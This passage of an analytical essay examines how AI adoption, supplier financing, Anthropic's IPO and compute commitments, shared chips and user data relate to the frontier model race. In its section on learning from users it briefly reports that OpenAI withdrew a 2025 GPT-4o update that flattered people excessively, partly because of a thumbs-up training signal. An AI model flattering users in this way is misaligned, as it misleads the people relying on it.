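A supplier might like the arrangement because it gets shares at a discount and reports more sales. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer that has no outside customers, and the developer spends the money training a model on that company's cloud. If the chips and electricity cost the cloud company $6 billion, it has paid a net $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion, and it can also report $10 billion in sales.

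More of Anthropic's suppliers have become investors in it since 2023. Its May funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and Anthropic named the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the other investors. In November, seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the public offering price, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. Google was due to own about 13 per cent of Anthropic after the offering. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together account for 31 per cent of Anthropic's contractual obligations.

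Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a lab that then buys its services, partly supports the objection, because a rich supplier can pay for frontier research before anyone else wants the product. It also makes Anthropic's valuation a less independent measure of how investors judge demand from its customers, since a supplier that gets part of its money back as sales can afford to pay more for the shares. But adoption eventually matters to the supplier too. If Claude's customers leave, Google loses money on its Anthropic shares and is left with data centre capacity that Anthropic no longer needs.

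Suppliers have also guaranteed some of Anthropic's payments. A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed in October to finance $63 billion of Broadcom chips and equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. Google has given a similar promise for $19 billion of Anthropic's rent at a data centre in Kentucky. The lenders can then worry less about how many people use Claude, because Broadcom and Google have taken on much of the risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, UA.News reports.

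The biggest suppliers are also raising outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Contracts with Anthropic help a company like Google justify its data centres to its investors, who can't easily check whether the final customers will appear.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by almost $400 billion because Anthropic kept signing contracts through the autumn and the totals cover different things. Reuters used an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains, while Tom's Hardware added up the deals that Anthropic named in its October filing. Anthropic left its own total blank until November.

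| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 29 September | At least $518 billion | Expected spending over ten years, from the confidential draft |
| Tom's Hardware, from the October filing | $782–807 billion | Named deals, with estimates for two that have no fixed price |
| Anthropic, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045, without deals that have no fixed price |
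| Anthropic, 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The deals with stated amounts in the Tom's Hardware count total $637 billion. The rest is at least $20 billion for AMD chips and an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's chips. Anthropic excluded such arrangements from its own total and estimated them separately at $150–175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Adding that estimate to the latest official figure gives more than $1 trillion.

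Anthropic won't necessarily pay all of the $895.4 billion it has committed. About $214 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The largest contract that Anthropic can easily leave is with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It is worth up to $120.5 billion, and from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end it. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on cloud spending, told CNBC that Anthropic and Amazon will almost certainly renegotiate their ten-year contract. The commitments for the 2040s are therefore poor evidence of what anyone will spend.

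The near-term bills are more informative. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, whereas its compute bill for all of 2023 was less than half a billion. Two rich companies could easily cover the 2023 bill without evidence of a return, but it is much harder to see who would keep giving $70 billion a year to a developer with few users. Investors would probably still fund frontier models without wide adoption, but on a much smaller scale, except at companies like Google and Meta that can spend profits from their other businesses.

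### The market fall of autumn 2026

If investors' belief in future returns sustains frontier spending, companies should scale back their spending plans when that belief weakens. Investors became more doubtful about AI in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq fell 5.3 per cent in October, its worst month since March 2025, and kept falling in early November. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, attributes the weakness to concern about capital spending, softer demand and a wish for returns. Other causes were rising interest rates and a 13 per cent fall in Nvidia's shares in one week, after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been ousted.

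Anthropic went ahead with its plans. It announced the $63 billion chip financing in late October, and its reported commitments grew by $5.5 billion between 2 and 10 November. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), Anthropic then priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million in response to demand. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17 per cent higher that day, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

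Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times, and another $26 billion from its suppliers, for a total of roughly $105 billion before any extra shares the banks running the sale could buy. Observer reports that the money would help Anthropic develop Claude further. Anthropic also said that a listing could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding, which presumably means depending less on its suppliers.

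Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor whom Moran quotes, thinks the market was moving from "compute at any cost" to a phase that rewards results. He thinks investors sold the companies that build and equip data centres and bought the one with fast-growing sales. This supports the view that usage matters to investors, although Ezekowitz is optimistic about Anthropic.

The autumn was a weak test, though, because the fall was only 5 per cent, customers were still spending more each quarter, and existing contracts had already determined much of what Anthropic would do the following year. We would learn far more from a year in which usage stalled while models kept improving.

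The effects could also take time to reach developers. Rising interest rates drove investors away from neoclouds, the heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips. Anthropic has a $41.3 billion contract with one of them, Lambda, and either side can end most of it if Lambda fails to secure its data-centre lease in time. If neoclouds can't borrow, Anthropic may get less compute than it planned for, even if it has plenty of cash.

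OpenAI has not yet faced the same public judgement, because it filed confidentially for a listing and then postponed it. Its losses grew in the second quarter, according to Mint. The delay may mean that OpenAI expected investors to be less enthusiastic, but companies postpone listings for many reasons, and the delay doesn't mean that OpenAI has cancelled any training runs.

Even a visible slowdown at the frontier would now be hard to attribute to investors, because safety concerns could also explain it. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly for safety. After the listing, he promised that Anthropic would pace its own training and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

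### Contracts that need customers

Frontier spending commitments also create pressure to increase adoption. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its compute commitments before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year accounts for $70.7 billion, and the rest averages about $117 billion a year. The money raised in November would cover at most about one year at that rate. Compute took 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter. Keeping it at that share would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

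Anthropic can't just order less computing capacity if customers are slow to arrive, because its contracts with Amazon and Google commit it to minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Almost any sale is better than leaving a chip it has paid for idle, so it has a strong incentive to cut prices, give away trials and hire salespeople. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, saw the size of Anthropic's marketing bill as a reminder that AI still needs selling, in a market that could become commoditised. However, most of that bill was fees to partners.

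Anthropic's customers can leave much faster than it can get out of its contracts. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warns that customers may spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

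This reverse pressure makes it harder to interpret the growth of adoption alongside frontier spending, since some of that adoption happens only because developers need customers to use their chips. It also means that a government promoting AI can make up for weak private demand. A ten-year contract to supply every public hospital would be worth most to a developer whose private sales had fallen short of its forecasts. If the developer would otherwise have had to renegotiate its compute contracts or cut its research, the hospital contract would keep frontier spending higher than the market alone would have supported.

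## Do the data centres and data behind everyday AI also help build frontier models?

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A chip used to answer a hospital's questions in the morning can run experiments for the next model in the evening. If most of the hardware that countries buy for everyday AI is this flexible, an adoption strategy also supplies hardware for the race to build frontier AI, even if the buyers didn't intend it to.

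### What training and inference need from a data centre

A large training run spreads one model over many thousands of chips. Each chip processes some of the training material and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips must combine their results before starting the next step, and they repeat this for weeks or months. So the developer needs very fast links between chips, and preferably identical chips, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones.

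Suppose a training cluster of 10,000 chips completes a step every second, and its owner replaces 1,000 of them with older chips that take 1.5 seconds. Unless engineers give the older chips less work, every step now takes 1.5 seconds and the cluster loses a third of its output. If the cluster were used for inference instead, the same replacement would reduce the number of answers by only about 3 per cent, because one server, or a small group of them, can answer a request without exchanging data with the rest.

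Reinforcement learning has blurred this distinction. The developer has a model attempt a task, such as fixing a software bug, many times and scores each attempt automatically, perhaps by running the repaired program. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and a model that tries 1,000 bugs 50 times each has to produce 50,000 attempts, some very long, before the training cluster can use them.

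The servers that produce the attempts don't need fast links to one another. They send finished attempts to the training cluster and receive new parameters from time to time. In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using scattered machines that volunteers had contributed. The model was far smaller than a frontier model, but the project showed that hardware unsuited to a traditional training run can still do much of the computing for this kind of training.

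### Which facilities can switch

Anthropic switches some of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier between serving customers and training models every day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that most of Rainier's million Trainium 2 chips served Claude's customers. In the evening, Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when requests increased. Rainier is spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, but it isn't clear whether any single run used chips in all three states.

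A data centre that serves customers needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so it has spare chips the rest of the time. This spare capacity exists only because of the customers, and it is a cheap source of research compute because Anthropic pays for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic can also try to sell the spare capacity. In spring 2026, it temporarily doubled usage allowances at off-peak times, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. The solar-powered inference sites that Webster imagines would have spare chips at night but no sunlight to power them, so they would be less useful for training then.

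Google's chips, called TPUs, can also both train and serve models. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them, partly because it had already trained and served models on TPUs, according to CNA's *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* explains that Anthropic's own software distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this lets it run each job on the chips best suited to it. For instance, it could send customers' requests to chips that are poor at training and keep the better ones for research.

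Something like this may have happened at Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built for its Grok models. The site mixes several generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware, drawing partly on a report by the brokerage Mirae Asset, says that xAI moved its main training work to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 and, by this account, uses it for inference. But IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the same capacity, roughly 220,000 chips, as serving both training and inference. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic uses the site to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which is inference done for training.

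Some chips can't train a model. The American company Groq designs chips only to run finished models quickly, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, has used them in a data centre in Dammam. A government that wanted to expand the use of AI without adding to training capacity might buy chips like these, or spread small servers across hospitals and tax offices.

Even this wouldn't fully separate everyday AI from frontier development, because a frontier developer that moved its customers onto inference-only chips would free its flexible chips for research. The separation is much greater when the scattered servers run an open-weight model and the frontier developer isn't involved.

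### When customers take chips from researchers

Everyday AI and frontier development share chips, so more of one can mean less of the other. The clearest documented case is from March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator. It brought in a million users in under an hour, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to borrow computing power from its research division to keep the generator running, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the decision to divert computing power "sacrificing the future for the present".

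A later reallocation at OpenAI is harder to classify. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers outside that effort were refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this description and said long-term research still received most of the compute.

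If the employees are right, competition for users moved compute at OpenAI from researchers with unusual ideas to the effort to match Google. That narrowed OpenAI's research but didn't necessarily slow the frontier race, because the favoured models were its frontier models. Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken it on independent tests.

By spring 2026, the shortage affected most of the industry. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that traffic through OpenAI's developer interface rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and March (tokens are the word fragments that models process). OpenAI shut its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Anthropic had so many outages that some business customers left, including one who preferred its model.

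Anthropic could presumably have prevented more of those outages by moving more chips from research to serving customers. Yet serving customers made up at most 27 per cent of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44 per cent a year earlier. Even allowing for more efficient models, these figures make it unlikely that customers displaced frontier research for long, at least at Anthropic.

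The shortage was probably worse for researchers without long-term contracts. The price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. A university group with $1 million could have rented about 364,000 hours before the rise and 245,000 after. Adoption can therefore take compute from academics even while frontier developers keep theirs.

### Less compute this quarter, more in three years

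When customer demand takes chips away from researchers, developers order more capacity, which can leave researchers with more chips later. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research. A surge in demand takes 20 of those 60 for 18 months, until new chips arrive. Without the surge, the developer would then have had 150 units, with 80 for research. Because the surge led it to order more chips, it has 220 units and can use 100 for research.

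The researchers lose 30 unit-years of compute (20 × 1.5) and then gain 20 a year, so they make up the loss three years after the surge and are ahead from then on. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the developer sharing the extra capacity with them. If it gave all 70 additional units to customers, they would never recover the lost compute.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 resembles the example. In April, Anthropic said its growth had strained its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable at busy times. It announced a deal with Amazon for nearly a gigawatt of capacity by the end of the year, both to serve customers and to keep Claude "at the frontier". Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of the year.

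Anthropic can't easily cancel most of its commitments, so the capacity will mostly exist even if the customers don't come, and they might not. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September (The Irish Times, *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers*, 2026). A developer that has to pay for chips it can't sell may well give them to its researchers for as long as it can afford the bills.

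A company with spare servers may also rent them to somebody else. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who have seen signs that some start-ups ordered too many. This suggests the shortage was no longer universal, though a start-up's spare servers are weak evidence about supply at the largest developers.

The expansion also includes chipmakers, memory makers and electricity suppliers, which want firm orders before they build plants that take years to finish. The five largest cloud companies have $2.8 trillion of leases, purchase commitments and contracts for data centres that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to the ratings agency Moody's. A factory built to meet those orders can supply memory for training models as easily as for running chatbots.

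Electricity may be the slowest part of expanding data centres. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has promised to bring new power generation online and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. In June, American regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. If these efforts succeed, the extra power will be available for research too. If permits and lawsuits delay new power stations for a decade, customers and researchers will keep competing for the same chips, and adoption will do less to expand frontier research.

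Rivals can also gain from this demand. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 (quoted in Willison 2026). SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time. The chips it rents out can't train Grok while Anthropic is using them, but Claude's customers are helping to fund one of Anthropic's competitors.

### From video games to AI chips

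Selling chips also pays for the design of better ones. Nvidia developed its graphics processors mainly for video games, which, like neural networks, need many simple calculations done at once. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom.

Gamers kept paying for Nvidia's research for some years after that. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia spent about $1.3 billion on research and development, roughly four times its revenue from data centres. More than half its total revenue came from gaming. People who bought graphics cards to play games didn't mean to fund AI research, so this is a good precedent for an adoption policy that accidentally advances the frontier.

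The precedent is weaker for Nvidia today. It spent about $13 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025 and about $34 billion on buying back its own shares, so it probably doesn't need another ministry's order to pay for its next chip. Extra sales may matter more to its challengers. Google used to reserve its TPUs for its own work, and outside customers such as Anthropic now give it a reason to develop them faster.

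Customer demand also influences chip design. If most buyers want cheap inference, chipmakers may focus on chips that are good for running models but poor for training them. That would reduce the benefit to frontier training, though by less than it once would have, because reinforcement learning needs so much inference.

### The Gulf campuses

Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, favours exporting American compute, though not to China. The largest data centres planned as part of American AI exports are in the Gulf. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that would be part of a five-gigawatt campus. The cluster's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Humain aimed for about 1.9 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2030.

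Several parties control the chips. The Emirati company G42 was to build Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies working there. The US government can limit the supply through export licences. In November 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is about a sixth of the number of chips at Colossus 1, though the newer chips are much more powerful than the older ones there.

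OpenAI presented Stargate UAE mainly as a way to serve users, saying it could reach everyone within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. It did not announce a frontier training run there. But the conditions that the US government publicly attached to the November licences covered security and reporting, and did not rule out training. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, which trains frontier models.

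The Gulf campuses can help frontier training even if none of it happens there. If OpenAI serves users in Mumbai from Abu Dhabi, it can use more of its American chips for research. As long as chips are the scarce input, OpenAI gains little from this, because the chips in Abu Dhabi could have gone to Texas instead. The campuses add more if electricity is the constraint, since the Gulf can supply power that American grids can't. The Emirates also promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those they host. If they wouldn't have done this without the deal, it adds directly to capacity in the country where most frontier training happens.

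### What developers learn from use

Users also provide data that can improve models. When somebody marks an answer as helpful or chooses between two drafts, the developer gets an example of what people prefer. Records of an agent's work can be more valuable. If a coding agent works on a bug for an hour, fails the tests and then passes them after a correction, the record shows which steps worked.

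AI companies' terms let them train on only some of this material. OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on data from businesses or from its API. In 2025 Anthropic gave consumers a similar choice, including those who use Claude Code on personal accounts, but the change did not apply to its commercial services. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so its most lucrative customers may provide little training data. A government that bought Claude for every ministry would probably provide little too.

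Developers can still learn from business customers without training on their records. For example, if a hospital complains that an agent confuses two drug names, engineers can write a thousand artificial prescriptions for drugs with similar names and train the next model on those.

Whether this gives a developer better models or merely more customers is the subject of *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper. In its model, a system succeeds at a task only if it can handle both the length of the task and its fragility, meaning how little room it leaves for mistakes. The chance of success is

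*p* = *G*<sub>H</sub>(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *h*) × *G*<sub>F</sub>(*q*<sub>F</sub> − *f*),

where *h* is the task's length, *f* is its fragility, and *q*<sub>H</sub> and *q*<sub>F</sub> are the system's abilities to cope with each. *G*<sub>H</sub> and *G*<sub>F</sub> turn the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability.

Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of coping with a task's length and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake. It must do both, so it succeeds 45 per cent of the time. If records of its use raise the first chance to 100 per cent, its success rate rises only to 50 per cent. If they instead raise the second to 80 per cent, its success rate rises to 72 per cent. The paper concludes that wide use gives a lasting advantage only when the records improve whichever ability is scarce. Otherwise, having more users mainly shifts profits from one company to another.

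The model also predicts that records help most with tasks like coding, where mistakes are visible and easy to undo, and less where failures are hidden or catastrophic. The paper offers no data to test this, and the public evidence is mixed.

User data can improve products. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired workers to write and rank answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this material to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The coding company Cursor reported in 2025 that retraining its autocomplete feature on users' choices raised the share of suggestions they accepted by 28 per cent.

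Neither result shows that a model became generally more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback, and the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

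Some of the largest recent gains did not depend on having customers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. A developer can keep training this way in its own data centre for as long as it has enough chips and good enough problems.

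Agents' records may be more useful than ratings, because they show how people do work that is hard to imitate with artificial problems. Chen argues that real-world use speeds up OpenAI's research by providing faster feedback, but he was defending the company against the charge that it had neglected research. A developer could test whether customers' records help by training the same frontier model with and without them, then comparing the two on tasks unlike any the customers had set. Developers with enough records to run this test have little reason to publish the results.

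## Do customers pay for the most capable model?

Adoption puts pressure on developers to race only if better models win customers. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its success depends on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models". In the risks it is required to disclose, it also warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. Customers' purchases are better evidence than either statement.

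### Many tokens, little money

OpenRouter and Vercel run services that let software developers send requests to models from many companies. Their customers can switch models easily, so their records are a good place to look for a capability premium, the extra that customers pay for a better model.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 their share of the tokens that could be matched to a named model was 69.1 per cent.

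Open-weight models receive a far smaller share of spending than of use. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June they processed 29 per cent of the tokens on its service and received under 4 per cent of the spending, while Anthropic processed 32 per cent of the tokens and received 61 per cent of the spending. Customers therefore paid Anthropic at least 13 times as much per token. On 22 August, the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens reached a record 62 per cent, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of that month's spending.

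Customers now pay a premium for some open-weight models too. Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel more than doubled in July, to 8.6 per cent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. More than 90 per cent of that growth went to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Their newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers who could have used DeepSeek for far less evidently thought these models were worth the extra cost.

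These figures show that customers pay for good models, which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Anthropic has received more than 60 per cent of Vercel's spending in every month since December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026), even though it didn't have the most capable model in every one of those months. Its best model sold poorly in the summer of 2026, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Willison's *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026). Many customers seem to want a model that is close to the most capable, at a price they can afford.

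Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) comes closer to supporting Anthropic. The investment firm found that a model's rank on intelligence tests predicted how much OpenRouter's customers used it, while its value for money did not. Activant calls this "tokenmaxxing", meaning that teams that don't know which model suits a task choose the most powerful one regardless of cost. But the models with the most traffic on OpenRouter that month were cheap open-weight ones, so intelligence rank can explain only part of what customers chose.

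Activant also doubts that the pattern will last. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI coding budget by April, then capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. Microsoft cancelled most of its internal Claude Code licences because of the cost. OpenRouter handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's tokens by Activant's estimate, mostly for start-ups and experiments, while large companies with stricter budgets tend to buy elsewhere.

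### What happens when a better model arrives

If customers care about capability, they should switch when somebody releases a better model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that OpenRouter's customers took up new models quickly and that each model's use settled within weeks. Some releases mainly took business from competing models, while others mainly attracted new users. Releases that attract new users put less pressure on rivals because they take little of their business.

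OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 32 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The article attributes this shift to the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7, which were particularly good at coding. It doesn't name the survey behind the figures, so they deserve some caution.

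OpenAI recovered in a similar way. Its annualised revenue rose 35 per cent in about half a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to the Financial Times. But it also cut the price of one of its flagship models by a factor of five that month, so we can't tell how many customers came for the better model and how many for the lower price.

Anthropic says that each new version of Claude has increased its sales, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter. Customers have little reason to keep an old version when the new one costs the same or less, so the revenue figure shows that they accept upgrades, but not how many would have left without them.

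The slowdown in Anthropic's growth is a better test, because its models fell behind for a while. Revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to quality, saying that users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra alone can explain little of the slowdown, since OpenAI released it only in September.

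Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts also slowed revenue growth. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a difference of $1.4 billion. It says lower prices cost it about $600 million, which would account for roughly two fifths of that difference, ignoring any extra use that the lower prices encouraged.

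Anthropic was also short of chips and had been trying to limit distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's answers. Distillation brings in revenue, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out, so blocking it would lower sales whatever customers thought of Claude. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much it earns this way. Developers who distill Claude have an unusual reason to want the most capable model, because they hope to copy it.

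Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, compared with an average of about $68 billion in the third quarter. That fits Mowshowitz's guess that growth was picking up again. But Anthropic had just cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent, which may explain some or all of the recovery. The quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' probably affected its sales in 2026, but nobody has shown by how much.

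### The price of standing still

Processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents by October 2026, according to figures from the investment-research company Morningstar that TechCentral.ie reports. The price fell by 97 per cent in about 22 months, halving roughly every four months.

At that rate, if a developer released nothing for a year, the going price for its model's level of performance would fall to about a seventh of what it was. Open-weight models are one reason. Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship.

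Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) argues that customers still pay extra for the most capable models, even though prices for any fixed level of capability have collapsed. It takes seriously but rejects the argument that falling prices show capability has become a commodity, which customers buy from whoever is cheapest. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives list prices for July 2026 that range from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5.

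If Morningstar is right, falling prices add to the pressure to race. A developer can charge a premium only for what cheaper models can't yet do, and those models can do more every month. The developer therefore has to release better models just to keep charging the same price.

Falling prices needn't reduce the money available for this, either. Morningstar finds that token use has grown by a much larger multiple than prices have fallen. Its analyst Malik Ahmed Khan says that even another 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending if use kept growing at its current pace. But an investor quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* warns that revenue may not grow as strongly as use.

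### Why customers stay

Customers don't all move to a better model when one appears. Switching models takes little work on OpenRouter, yet only 35.8 per cent of its applications used two or more models in April 2026, and the median application sent all its tokens to a single model (*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026)). A year earlier, Fradkin found that using several models was common.

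The size of the applications may explain much of the difference. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026) reports that the smallest applications on Vercel's service mostly use a single model, while most of those with over a million requests use 11 or more. The customers who spend the most are therefore the most ready to move work between models. Many business tools also now have software that chooses a model for each request as a standard feature, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). It can send hard requests to the best model and easy ones to the cheapest.

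Companies that build their work around one developer's products are harder for rivals to win over. More than half of Anthropic's customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025 (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)). A firm that has connected Claude to its files, trained its staff to use it and written instructions for it would have to redo some of that work if it switched to another developer.

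Anthropic's existing customers have not left in large numbers. In September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated 140 to 170 per cent. But retention this high doesn't prove that customers are stuck, because satisfied customers would also spend more. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that many have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

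Customers' existing suppliers also affect which model they buy, since nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through the large cloud companies. A hospital that already has an Amazon account and an approved security review can add Claude without finding a new supplier, which makes it easier to sell a model that is merely good enough. But this does less to keep the hospital using Claude, because the large clouds also sell rival models and the hospital can change models without changing clouds.

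Switching costs protect a developer whose model has fallen behind, which reduces the pressure to respond to every release. But they also make it worth winning customers early, as with Huawei's 5G equipment. An adoption policy brings in buyers who haven't yet chosen a model, so developers have more reason to compete for them than for a company that settled on Claude in 2025.

### Seven weeks in the lead

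Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Suppose a lead is worth $100 million a week in extra profit, and a developer could take it by spending another $1 billion on its next model. If the lead lasts seven weeks and every customer then leaves for the new leader, the developer earns back only $700 million of the $1 billion. If customers who provide 30 per cent of that profit stay for another 40 weeks, it earns a further $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $900 million. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of a lead depends on how many customers stay after it ends as well as on how long it lasts.

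Short leads can also make developers release faster. A company that is behind knows it can catch up soon, and the leader knows it has only weeks to sign up customers before a competitor overtakes it. Delaying a release by two months for more testing might use up the whole lead.

During its "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI told teams to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising, shopping tools and health agents (Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025)). It delayed new sources of income to keep its users. However, OpenAI's memos were about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalised, and a company can do much of that without a more capable model.

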